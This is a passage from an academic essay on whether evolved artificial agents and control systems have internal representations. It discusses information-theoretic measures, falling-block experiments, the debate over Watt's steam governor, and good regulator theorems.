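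Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, describe *R* as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed". This is a little misleading. Suppose a robot's only light sensor is on its front or its back, and a lamp is ahead of it or behind it, with all four combinations equally likely. The sensor responds if the lamp is on the same side of the robot as the sensor, and an internal state records which side the sensor is on. Neither the internal state nor the sensor reading alone carries any information about the lamp's position, but together they determine it. *R* for the lamp's position is therefore one bit, even though the robot would have no information about it with its eyes closed.

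The internal state in this example seems to represent the sensor's location, yet *R* counts it as carrying information about the lamp. Such cases may be common. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, note that the information shared by world, internal state and sensors together is mostly negative. This means that internal states usually carry more information about the world in combination with the sensors than they do alone. A high *R* for a feature therefore does not show that the state represents that feature, because the state may only help the agent interpret its sensors.

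We can also use *R* to work out the least information that a task demands. Suppose the sensors leave two equally likely possibilities, each calls for a different action, and one action settles the outcome. To be right with probability *p*, an agent needs

*R* ≥ 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

A perfect score requires a full bit of information, but being right 80 per cent of the time requires only 0.28 bits. If current sensor readings alone determine the correct response on most trials, an agent can score well overall with no internal information. How much information a task forces an agent to carry inside therefore depends partly on how well the agent has to perform.

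### Blocks that fall diagonally

Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents for a harder version of Beer's task to see whether *R* rises as agents improve. A block two or four units wide falls through a 20-by-20 grid, moving one unit down and one unit sideways at each step. The agent slides along the bottom and must catch small blocks and avoid large ones. It has four on-off sensors, two on each side of a blind gap two units wide.

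The gap makes most sensor readings ambiguous. If only the two inner sensors respond, the block must be large, because a small one could not span the gap. If exactly one inner sensor responds, the block must be small. The other five possible readings fit more than one situation. No single reading gives the block's direction of movement, so the agent has to combine readings from at least two moments to predict where the block will land.

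Marstaller and colleagues say that agents can solve this task only with memory, though they do not show the data. But they adapted the task from van Dartel and colleagues, whose memoryless agents could categorise ambiguous objects. Schossau and colleagues also hold that a purely reactive machine cannot solve it, but add that unsuccessful populations usually get stuck at about 80 per cent of the maximum score. Memory therefore seems necessary for perfect performance on this task, but it is less clear that good performance requires it.

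The researchers evolved two kinds of network, artificial neural networks and Markov brains, each with four sensor nodes, ten hidden nodes and two motor nodes. In the neural networks, a node's new value was a weighted sum of other nodes' values, mapped to the range −1 to 1. In the Markov brains, every node was either on or off, and small logic gates with evolved rules set the nodes' next values. Evolution could rewire both kinds. They ran 200 populations of each for 10,000 generations and tested every network on all 80 combinations of size, direction and starting position.

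Eighteen of the 200 runs with Markov brains produced a perfect score. None of the neural networks did, although the best made the right choice in 77 of the 80 trials.

To calculate *R*, the researchers reduced the environment to four binary features: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the agent's left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. The first feature cannot contribute to *R* for the present moment, because the sensor readings already determine it.

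*R* rose over evolution in both kinds of network and ended significantly higher in the Markov brains. It was also higher when measured against the environment one step earlier than against its current state, and higher still for two steps earlier, but lower for three. Marstaller and colleagues suggest this is because an agent needs two steps to detect a block's direction and must move soon afterwards.

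Measurements of one Markov brain with a perfect score showed that some nodes carried information mainly about one feature and others about several, and that a node's role could change over the generations. Information about most features was spread over several nodes. The network also used its motor nodes as memory, and some internal nodes read from them, so its movements affected its later decisions.

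### Does a high score show use?

A network can carry information that never affects its behaviour. If we give an agent an extra memory cell that records the block's direction, and connect nothing to the cell's output, *R* may rise by as much as a bit while behaviour stays exactly the same. Schossau and colleagues make the same point with an agent that represents an approaching threat but does not respond to it. They propose rewarding *R* as well as performance during artificial evolution, partly because a mutation that adds information may be useless at first. Selection for performance alone could eliminate that mutation before later ones put the information to use.

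The evolutionary evidence fits this reading. *R* correlated with performance at 0.55 across the 200 runs with Markov brains, but at −0.10 across the neural networks, which is not significantly different from zero. In an earlier experiment, Marstaller and colleagues found that *R* stayed roughly constant in neural networks with fixed wiring even as their performance improved. Hintze and colleagues explain that, because of its feedback connections, such a network probably keeps some information about its surroundings from the start and has to evolve the ability to use it.

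There is some evidence that the Markov brains used their internal states. As they evolved, their sensor readings became a poorer guide to what their motors would do at the next step, after a brief early improvement, so signals other than the latest readings must have been driving the motors. The researchers point out that these signals could be delayed responses to earlier readings, but a delayed response also has to pass through internal states. This supports the view that the networks' behaviour depended increasingly on internal state. It does not show whether a state that carries information about size affects behaviour because it carries that information.

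Causation can also run the other way, from the agent's behaviour to *R*. An agent that has correctly started to avoid a large block is in a different motor state from one that is waiting under a small block. Since *M* includes the motor nodes, *R* for size may be high late in a trial because the agent has already sorted the blocks. Fitzpatrick had found the same effect in his agent's interneurons.

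Marstaller and colleagues do describe a way to test cause, which is to force a node to stay on or off and check whether performance changes. A node is inert if performance stays the same. If performance changes, the node matters, though perhaps for a reason unrelated to the feature it carries. As with Fitzpatrick's kicks, a more informative test would give the node the value it has for a block moving the other way.

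### Information spread over several nodes

Even a complete list of what each node carries can miss information. Hintze and colleagues compared Markov brains with two types of neural network on a similar task, where agents again had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. One type had simple feedback connections, and the other was the long short-term memory network, which has built-in machinery for storing and updating values. They measured how "smeared" the information was in each agent that performed perfectly, meaning how far one node carried several features or several nodes carried the same one. To score a single node, they took the smaller value in each pair of features and added these up. A node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size would score 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7.

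Markov brains had the least smearing and simple recurrent networks the most. The network types ranked in the same order for vulnerability to sensor noise, and Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make networks fragile. This is plausible, but they fitted their trend line to only three averages, one per network type, and the types differ in many other ways. Their measure also adds up bits without correcting for the total, so a network that carries more information overall will tend to look more smeared.

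In this version of the task, 130 of the 400 runs with simple recurrent networks produced a perfect agent, compared with 154 for Markov brains. Neural networks can therefore do this kind of task perfectly, and the fact that Marstaller's networks did not reach a perfect score in the earlier experiment does not show that neural networks in general cannot form representations.

Information can be harder to find than smearing alone would make it. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) evolved Markov brains to read a string of random bits and report the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. The outputs don't affect the inputs, so no body can help with the task. In 100 of 250 runs, a network evolved that did it perfectly.

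The simplest of these networks passed each bit along a chain of nodes. Another stored the oldest bit across two nodes. One node held a later bit, and the other held a 1 if that bit and the oldest one differed and a 0 if they were the same. Neither node alone carried any information about the oldest bit, but together they determined it. Bohm and colleagues compare this to encryption, with one node as the key to the other.

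Someone who tested the nodes one at a time would have concluded that this network had no memory of the bit it was about to report correctly. Bohm and colleagues therefore check every combination of memory nodes and find the smallest set that predicts a feature. Eight nodes have 255 combinations, and each additional node roughly doubles that number, which limits the method to small networks.

A set of nodes can predict a feature without helping to produce the behaviour, if it only mirrors the set that does. Bohm and colleagues could rule out some of these coincidental predictors by checking the network's wiring, because a node with no connection to the output cannot cause it. In other cases, the wiring did not show whether a set helped produce the behaviour or only mirrored one that did.

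They also used a more difficult version of the falling-block task. The agent had to catch blocks two units wide, avoid blocks four units wide, and catch blocks three units wide only if they were moving right. Some networks succeeded from all 120 starting conditions. Yet for many of the features that seem essential to the task, no combination of these networks' memory nodes carried complete information, even in the last quarter of each fall.

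Bohm and colleagues offer two explanations. The agent may have moved so that its later sensor readings carried the missing information, which would make the world part of its memory. Or it may have chosen an action, stuck to it, and lost the information it had used to choose. The second explanation fits the simplest network they analysed well. Late in the block's fall, that network no longer carried any information it had once had about the block's size. Its sensors had no influence on its movements, and a single memory node kept the motors going in the chosen direction.

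The minimum applies at the moment when the agent needs the information for the task, so someone who measures *R* afterwards may find very little of it.

### Comparing two objects seen at different times

In 2008, Paul Williams, Randall Beer and Michael Gasser introduced a task in which an agent must catch the second of two falling objects only if it is smaller than the first. The task seems to require memory. The agent should catch a medium-sized object after a large one but not after a small one, so it cannot decide from the second object alone, and the first has gone by the time the second appears.

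This task fits Clark and Toribio's description of a representation-hungry problem, since it depends on an absent object and on a relation between two sizes. The largely disembodied agents that evolved for it carry the first object's size forward mainly in their neural activity. Other agents depend strongly on their bodies. Candadai (2021), in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, describes one that had no explicit internal store and instead used its position in the environment as memory.

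An agent could store the first object's size in its own position, for example by moving further to one side after a larger object. The second object would then appear in a different part of its view, so the agent's sensor readings would also depend on the first object. An experimenter could test whether an agent relies on its position or its neurons by intervening between the two objects. Sliding the agent sideways should disrupt one that relies on its position, and resetting its neurons should disrupt one that relies on them. For the agent that uses its position, *R* depends on where we draw the boundary, as it did for the agent that moved to the side the block went.

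So a task can force an agent to preserve information without forcing its nervous system to store it. The smell task and Buckley's randomly placed lights seem to leave an agent fewer places to keep it.

In 2015, Beer and Williams published an analysis of one agent for the relational task, using both information theory and dynamical systems theory. In his abstract for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Beer describes these as two mathematical lenses for examining any system, and thinks it a mistake to ask which is right.

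With the first lens, they followed information about the two sizes as it moved through the agent and came together in a decision. With the second, they used much the same technique as Beer had with circles and diamonds. At each moment of the second object's fall, they held the sensory input fixed and worked out where the neurons would settle. Early in the fall, there was one resting state, and the neurons headed towards it whatever the sizes of the objects. Later there were two, and the neurons headed towards one in trials that would end in a catch and the other in trials that would end in avoidance.

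The two descriptions fit together because the neurons hold information about the first object only while different first objects leave them in different states. Suppose the first object has one of two equally likely sizes. If the two sizes leave the neurons in distinct states, those states carry one bit about size. If the states merge before the second object arrives, the neurons lose that bit, and an agent that has not stored it elsewhere can only guess the first object's size. If the states remain distinct, the neurons are in different states when the second object appears, and the same second object can send them to different resting states.

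Once the trials have separated into two groups, the neurons carry information about which object was smaller. The states within each group may then converge, so that the neurons no longer carry information about the exact sizes. Measured in bits, this loss would look like the forgetting in Bohm's networks; in dynamical terms, it happens because several paths lead to the same resting state.

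## If the dynamics explain the behaviour, is anything left for representations to explain?

Beer and Williams could describe how their agent's neurons moved towards one resting state or another without mentioning information. If equations predict everything an agent does, it is not obvious what is added by saying that some of its states represent something. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995) that for some systems, talking about representations adds nothing. His main example was a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed.

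### The steam engine governor

A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom, and speeds up when the boiler delivers more steam. James Watt's governor compensates for both. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from a vertical spindle, which turns with the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

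Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. It would need internal symbols for speed and pressure, and a series of steps for processing them. Watt's governor has no such steps, because its parts all act continuously and at the same time. Van Gelder thought that cognition might work more like Watt's governor.

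The arms obey the equation

d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed and *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle. The first term swings the arms outwards. The second, which depends on gravity *g* and arm length *l*, pulls them down, and the third is friction at the hinges. In a second equation, the engine's speed depends on the valve, which the arms control, so speed and angle continuously affect each other.

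Van Gelder called it misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Bechtel (1998) defended the claim in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. On his account, a representation carries information about something for a user, which acts on the representation because of that information. In the governor, the angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses it.

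Van Gelder points out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations describe one without using the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert speed into a form that the linkage could use. To understand the governor, someone would first need to know how the arms register speed.

Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, which is why his account includes a user. But van Gelder further claimed that the two are properly correlated only when the engine is running steadily. At other times the arms lag behind the speed, even as they move the valve.

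Solving the equation for speed shows how much this can matter:

(*n*ω)² = [d²θ/d*t*² + *r* dθ/d*t* + (*g*/*l*) sin θ] / (cos θ sin θ)

The spindle's speed depends on the angle of the arms and on that angle's velocity and acceleration. If arms half a metre long are steady at 45 degrees, the spindle is turning about 50 times a minute. If they are at the same angle but just beginning to swing outwards, with an acceleration of 4 radians per second squared, it is turning about 57 times a minute. The linkage responds only to the angle, so the valve is equally open in both cases.

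Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or wrong. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he gives the example of a radiation-leak detector that has only ever produced false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks, because indicating leaks is their function. This is a good answer for the governor, since Watt gave the arms their function. It is harder to apply to an evolved network, where researchers must first work out what function, if any, each part has.

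Van Gelder's deepest objection was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, which he considered too subtle a relationship to describe as one standing for the other. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a state can stand in for something and also help to change it. He seems to be right, since a speedometer still represents a car's speed when the driver brakes in response to the reading and so changes it.

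The two philosophers also start from different definitions of representation. Van Gelder followed Haugeland, who requires a representation to belong to a wider scheme and to stand in for something that is not always available. Bechtel requires neither. Because the spindle connects the arms to the flywheel the whole time, the arms can meet Bechtel's definition and fail Haugeland's without van Gelder or Bechtel being wrong about the governor.

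### The commentaries on Beer's agent

Beer objected to representations in his circle-catching agent on grounds that did not depend on the governor. He argued that internal state cannot be enough for representation, because nearly every physical system has it. If "representation" meant only an internal state that correlates with something, the theory that minds work by manipulating representations would lose its empirical force. He was willing to use the word if researchers could reliably find internal states that re-present an agent's goals and surroundings.

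Andy Clark accepted Beer's analysis of the agent but doubted that the approach would extend to agents that know things. His commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, describes cases where people's actions don't match what they know. He imagines a child playing the circles-and-diamonds task as a video game. She makes a move, knows at once that it is a mistake, and cannot stop herself. People also read a sign that says not to flush a faulty toilet, understand it, and flush anyway.

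Beer's agent has one network for everything, so its movements are the only evidence of what it judges. Clark thinks people have several interacting systems, some more involved in controlling movement and others in planning and judgement. Describing certain states by their content, such as "the goal is the circle", would mark their special role. He does not insist that these states are in the brain, since people can also keep track of a number on their fingers.

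Clark makes a related objection to Beer's account of decisions. To find when his agent had decided, Beer looked for the point after which switching the object no longer changed the outcome. Clark replies that people can make a firm decision and later change their minds, even without new information, and it would be odd to say that they had not decided until it was too late to change. He admits that he may seem to be changing the challenge, from tasks that depend on absent things to mistakes that an agent can recognise in itself. His example describes a capacity that a model of human cognition would have to explain, though it does not reveal anything that Beer missed in his own agent.

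In *Mind/body problems?*, Manuel de Pinedo and Jason Noble agree with Beer's rejection of internal representations but object that he still assumed, like his opponents, that knowledge would have to be inside the agent. They attribute knowledge to the agent in its environment. They also argue that researchers need descriptions of the whole agent, because a reader given only Beer's equations would find it extremely difficult to see that the system's activity serves to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

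De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble developed the argument in a longer paper, *Beyond persons* (2007), which uses Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who sees all the buildings in Oxford and then asks where the university is. They argue that someone who looks for an agent's knowledge among its neurons makes the same kind of mistake. Saying that a frog sticks out its tongue to catch what it sees as a fly explains what the whole frog does. Describing its nerve cells answers a different question, how the frog is able to do it. Symons (2001), in *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis*, similarly regards talk of representations as indispensable in psychology but does not locate them in the brain.

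This lets researchers say that an agent knows something without finding a part of it that corresponds to that knowledge. However, they still need to test their descriptions of the whole agent. "Circle catcher" describes what Beer selected his agent to do, but the agent also catches short lines and some very wide diamonds. Clark's child is difficult for this view too. The child and the game together fail to catch the circle, although she knows what she should have done. De Pinedo and Noble could reply that her knowledge shows in other behaviour, such as a groan, but someone would still have to explain why her groan reflected that knowledge when her hand movement did not.

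In his commentary *Making Room for Representation*, Seth Bullock (2003) distinguishes two reasons why a dynamical analysis might not mention representations. The analysis might describe every system in terms that leave them out, as a description of colliding atoms would, and so find none even in a traditional artificial intelligence program built to manipulate symbols. Alternatively, it might be able to reveal representations where they exist, in which case failing to find any would be informative. Bullock adds that an agent's representations may correspond to things that matter to its mechanism but do not appear in our description of the task.

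Applying the same analysis to an agent already known to have representations would test the method. If it missed them, its failure to find any in Beer's agent would be only weak evidence that the agent lacks them.

The titles in the journal's contents, listed in the bibliography dblp, show how far opinions differed. Shimon Edelman called his commentary "But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations", and Beer called his reply to the commentaries "Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture". Beer's title fits the position he had taken in his paper, because an arch is held up by its stones pressing on one another, not by any single stone.

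### What modellers hold constant

Van Gelder argued that the governor operates smoothly and continuously, so dividing its operation into separate steps would be arbitrary. Weinberger and Allen (2022), in *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, reply that dynamical models already contain divisions, which the modellers chose.

The equation for the arms, for example, treats the engine's speed as a constant, although the governor exists because the speed changes. Van Gelder introduced the equation by imagining the governor disconnected from the valve. Under that condition, the equation shows where the arms would settle at a given speed and how far they are from settling. The speed varies in the second equation, so a modeller using both can treat the governor as always moving towards a resting position that itself keeps moving.

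Beer and Williams call this method a quasistatic approximation. They used it to find their agent's resting states, and Beer used a similar method to make his maps of movement under circles and diamonds.

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer went further with the agent that had to learn which smell meant edible food. They first held the inputs constant to find where its neurons' activity would settle, then recorded that activity during the task at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment. They treated each cluster of recordings as one state and obtained a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. The machine had two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food.

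The researchers called the diagram a mere summary of the dynamics, but also wrote that the circuit implements it. Weinberger and Allen think both descriptions are reasonable. The diagram leaves out a great deal, but its states match structure that the dynamical analysis had already found, so it is not arbitrary. Continuous change and feedback therefore do not rule out a description in separate steps.

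This analysis partly answers Bullock. Which cycle the neurons are in is a good candidate for a representation of the current rule, because it depends on past rewards and punishments and determines how the agent responds to the next smell. Just after the experimenters swap the foods, the neurons are still in the old cycle, so the agent should respond wrongly until the punishment moves them to the other one. Its out-of-date internal state explains the mistake.

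Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks opponents of representation have relied too much on intuitions about simple systems such as the governor. He suggests comparing cognition with the MONIAC, a computer that used flowing water to model an economy. Its flows changed continuously and affected one another, as the governor's parts do, but the water stood for money. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, likewise argues that structures that process information can emerge in dynamical systems, so a full account of cognition needs both dynamical and information-processing descriptions.

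Weinberger and Allen also warn that a model with separate states does not prove that the system has them, just as a smooth curve does not prove that it lacks them. Each case needs its own analysis. Zednik (2011) counts Beer's account of the circle-catching agent among the dynamical explanations that identify parts and what they do, so one can still look for representations among those parts.

### Ramsey, Shea and the governor's arms

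Finding that a part affects behaviour does not show that it represents anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey posed what he called the job description challenge: anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it functions as one, rather than merely as a link in a causal chain. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and the gun cannot fire without it. But the pin only passes on the trigger's effect, and saying that it represents the trigger adds nothing to the explanation of how the gun fires.

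Ramsey thought that many of the detectors described in neuroscience were no more representations than firing pins are. He was more favourable to internal models, whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the things they model. A system can use such a model as a stand-in for those things, much as a traveller uses a map, and this use helps to explain what the system does.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from the task a system performs. He defines a task as an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied conditions, and as a result of a process such as evolution, learning or design. Shea then asks which relations between internal states and the world explain how the system achieves this outcome. The relation may be a correlation or a match in structure. What a state represents depends on the relation the system exploits, so a simple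 detector can represent something.

The two accounts seem to imply different things about the governor's arms. On Shea's account, the governor's task is to keep the engine within a narrow range of speeds under different loads. It succeeds because the angle of the arms correlates with speed, so the angle represents speed. If someone lifts the arms by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows down, even though its speed was right. On this account, the angle has misrepresented the speed, which explains the failure.

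By Ramsey's standard, the arms are only a link between the spindle and the valve. Once we know how the spindle moves the arms and how the arms move the valve, we have explained the governor. Bechtel points out that Watt added the arms for a purpose, but this does not make them representations, because a gunsmith also adds a firing pin for a purpose.

Shea's account has its own difficulty, because what the angle represents depends on how we describe the task. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the governor does not keep speed constant. Under a heavier load, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, because the arms must hang lower to keep the valve further open. He therefore prefers to say that the governor matches steam supply to demand. If that is its task, the angle might represent the load instead of the speed.

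Speed is still a better candidate than load for what the arm angle represents. If the boiler delivers more steam while the load stays the same, the engine speeds up and the arms rise. Read as a measure of load, the higher angle would wrongly indicate that the load had fallen, but it correctly indicates that the speed has risen. The governor corrects a change in speed in the same way whether the load or the boiler caused it.

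Ramsey and Shea should agree about a slightly different machine. Suppose a mill owner adds a drum that turns once a day, with pegs that open the valve a little just before each loom starts. The drum works only because the spacing of the pegs matches the looms' timetable, so the pegs stand in for events that have not yet happened. On a holiday when no loom starts, the drum will still open the valve and the engine will briefly run too fast. An ordinary governor would not make this mistake, because it responds only after the speed has changed.

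In his reply to reviewers, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2021) reports that Elisabeth Camp pressed him on what exactly qualifies as a structural representation on his account. The pegs are an easy case because someone placed them according to the timetable. In an evolved network, an observer can often find some loose match in structure, so researchers must also show that the network depends on that match.

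### Disagreements that an experiment could settle

Van Gelder and Bechtel would predict the same movements in any experiment on the governor. If someone lifts the arms, both expect the engine to slow down. Bechtel can call this a misrepresentation and van Gelder a disturbance, but no measurement will show which word is right. The same is true of Ramsey and Shea's disagreement about the arms. De Pinedo and Noble suspect that their dispute with Beer is about more than terminology, but they do not name an experiment in which his agent would behave differently if they were right.

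Researchers who use the term "representation" have not settled its meaning either. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery discuss their survey of psychologists and neuroscientists, who were committed to the importance of representations but did not really know what the term meant.

Whether a particular behaviour requires representations is partly an empirical question, and simple models have changed what observers can safely infer. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, describe oil droplets that follow chemical gradients much as bacteria do. They do not regard the droplets as cognitive, but the droplets and Beer's agents do things that researchers traditionally expected to involve internal representations.

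Claims about representation also lead to different predictions when they specify what a state does. If the governor's arms represent speed to the valve, a given arm angle should always produce the same valve opening, whatever caused the angle. The governor passes this test. In Beer's agent, by contrast, the same neurons are active for both shapes, and the effect of their activity depends on where the object is and what the other neurons are doing. The governor, van Gelder's example of a machine without representations, therefore has a clearer candidate for a representation than Beer's agent does. This weakens the governor as an argument against representations, but it also means that Bechtel's defence of the arms as representations does not simply apply to Beer's network.

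Researchers could also test Clark's distinction between judgement and action by evolving an agent with a second output that signals a mistake before any reward or punishment arrives. If the agent has a separate judgement about the object, the signal should sometimes be right when the movement is wrong. Intervening on the state behind that judgement should also be able to change the signal without changing the movement under way. If every intervention that changes one also changes the other, there is little reason to credit the agent with a judgement separate from its behaviour.

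## Does success at control prove that an agent has a model of its world?

Philosophers have argued over whether the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's speed. Some control theorists have claimed more broadly that anything that controls a system well must be, or contain, a model of that system. If this were true in a useful sense, an observer could infer from an agent's success alone that it has a model. Mathematicians and engineers have proved several theorems along these lines, but they mean different things by "model", and some of the theorems concern only the agent's behaviour.

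### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known version of the claim that successful control requires a model comes from Conant and Ashby (1970). *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* argues that anyone designing a complex regulator must make a model of the system it will regulate. It also concludes that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

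In their set-up, the state of a system and the action of a regulator jointly determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy, or uncertainty, of the outcome as low as possible. The best regulator therefore produces the most predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good. For example, a thermostat that held a room at exactly 5 degrees would be perfect by this measure.

The proof is short. Suppose that in a certain state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could lower the entropy by producing the commoner of the two outcomes more often. An optimal regulator therefore never varies its actions in a way that changes the outcome, and it might as well take the same action whenever the system is in that state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that does so the simplest. Its action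 *r* is a function of the system's state *s*:

*r* = *h*(*s*)

This function is all they mean by a model. They acknowledge that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

The mathematician John Baez questioned in a 2016 blog post whether Conant and Ashby proved what they set out to prove. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains two of the problems. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system, so it never has to infer the system's state. Their definition of a model is also very weak, because a regulator that just copied the system's state as its output would count as a model, however complex the system was.

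By this definition, even a regulator that ignores the system can count as a model of it. If the outcome depends only on the regulator's action, a regulator that always does the same thing makes the outcome perfectly predictable. The function *h* then gives the same action for every state, so the regulator counts as a model of any system it is connected to.

Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. The regulator makes optimal decisions and receives its information in two parts. It must store what it needs from the first part, using as little memory as possible, before the second part determines which of many possible decisions it faces. The stored information must then correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first part.

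Suppose an animal sees a hawk fly into a wood and later has to choose a path home. If the choice is always between the same two paths, it only needs to remember which one is safer. If the available paths and the food along them vary, it needs to remember how likely the hawk is to be near each path. If storing more took no extra resources, it could keep everything it saw and work out the probabilities later.

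Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, instead measures success by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the outcomes. A regulator is good if it makes this program shorter than it would be without regulation. Ruffini proves that the more a regulator shortens the program, the more strongly the result favours pairs of world and regulator that share a lot of information. This is evidence that the two are related, but the shared information is not necessarily a model that the regulator uses.

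### The internal model principle

A related result from control engineering does concern the inside of the controller. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version of it for systems with a finite number of states.

A light alternates between left and right at every step, and an agent has to keep facing it. The agent's two internal states, L and R, determine which way it faces, and it normally switches between them at every step. Its only sensor signals an error when the agent faces away from the light. The agent then stays in the same state for one step, which synchronises it with the light.

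This agent meets Wonham's four assumptions. It synchronises with the light from any starting point (internal stability) and then always faces it (perfect regulation). While it is facing the light, its next state depends only on its present state (error feedback). Its states differ when the light's position differs (detectability).

Once the agent is following the light exactly, the error signal stops, so the agent gets no new information about the light. It can keep facing the light only if its own states change in the same way as the light. Wonham proves that under these assumptions the controller must contain a faithful copy of the dynamics that produce the signal it follows.

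Many industrial controllers have a component that adds up past errors. When a car whose cruise control has this component climbs a long, even hill, the sum settles at a value that gives the engine the extra power it needs, and stays there once the car is back at its set speed. That constant value is an adequate model of the constant slope. The principle does not apply to Watt's governor, which keeps no such sum, because the governor lets the engine slow slightly under a heavier load.

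The assumption of error feedback is close to the conclusion, since it means that the controller runs by itself whenever it makes no errors. Wonham also states a stronger version, which derives error feedback from the assumption that regulation stays perfect when the system's properties vary. But few animals or robots regulate anything perfectly. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the principle with theories in which agents update beliefs about their environment. Its result requires a controller that can fully observe the system it controls, which embodied agents usually cannot do.

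### A theorem for embodied agents

Four of the same researchers removed that requirement in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to any agent that succeeds at regulation, provided that the agent and its environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps.

Let *x* be the agent's internal state and *y* the state of its environment, which can include the agent's own position. At each step, *x* determines the agent's action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *y*′ and gives the agent a sensor value *s*, and *x* and *s* together determine the agent's next state *x*′. The theorem uses four further definitions:

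- The good set contains every pair (*x*, *y*) that an observer counts as success. For a thermostat, it might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. For an animal, it might be those in which its own body temperature is in a healthy range.
- A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the coupled system never leaves once it is there. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists, so it has to succeed from some starting points but not from all.
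- A belief map ψ assigns to each internal state *x* a set of possible environment states, ψ(*x*). The observer interprets the agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of them. If the set has one member, the agent is certain, and if it contains every environment state, the agent is completely uncertain.
- Updating is consistent if the attributed beliefs change as those of a reasonable person would. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in *B*, takes action *a* and then senses *s* can work out where the environment may be now:

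update(*B*, *a*, *s*) = {*y*′ : some *y* in *B* leads to *y*′ and *s* when the action is *a*}

The agent's next attributed belief must include all of these states. It may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

There is a proof that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having a model of its environment, updating its beliefs consistently, and always believing that its goal is being met.

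To see why, let ψ(*x*) contain every *y* for which the pair (*x*, *y*) is in a given regulating set. If the agent is in state *x* and the environment is in a state *y* in ψ(*x*), then (*x*, *y*) is in the regulating set, so the next pair, (*x*′, *y*′), must be in it too. Therefore *y*′ is in ψ(*x*′), as consistent updating requires. The agent also always believes that its goal is being met, because the whole regulating set lies within the good set. Conversely, beliefs that update consistently define a set of pairs that the coupled system never leaves.

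### The alternating light and the doorstop

Without its sensor, the agent that faces the alternating light still switches between L and R at every step, but nothing can correct it if it starts out of step. If we write the agent's state first and the light's position second, the pair (L, L) leads to (R, R), which leads back to (L, L). These two pairs form a regulating set. In this set, the agent's state L is paired only with the light on the left, so the observer interprets L as certainty that the light is on the left.

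The agent cannot sense anything, yet the belief attributed to it is correct at every step. At the next step this belief switches to R, which is what a person would conclude if they knew that the light had been on the left and that it alternates.

If the agent starts in state L with the light on the right, its attributed belief is always wrong. But an observer with another goal in mind could interpret the same states differently:

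| What the observer counts as success | Largest regulating set | Belief attributed to the agent in state L |
|---|---|---|
| The agent faces the light | {(L, L), (R, R)} | The light is on the left |
| The agent faces away from the light | {(L, R), (R, L)} | The light is on the right |
| Anything | All four pairs | The light could be on either side |

The agent's mechanism is the same in every row, which is why Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. They are developing Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. The observer has to choose which part of the world is the agent, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use.

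The system's dynamics limit which of these interpretations are consistent. For example, we cannot consistently interpret both of the agent's states as certainty that this light is on the left. After one step the light will be on the right, and an agent that knew how the light behaves would not still believe it was on the left.

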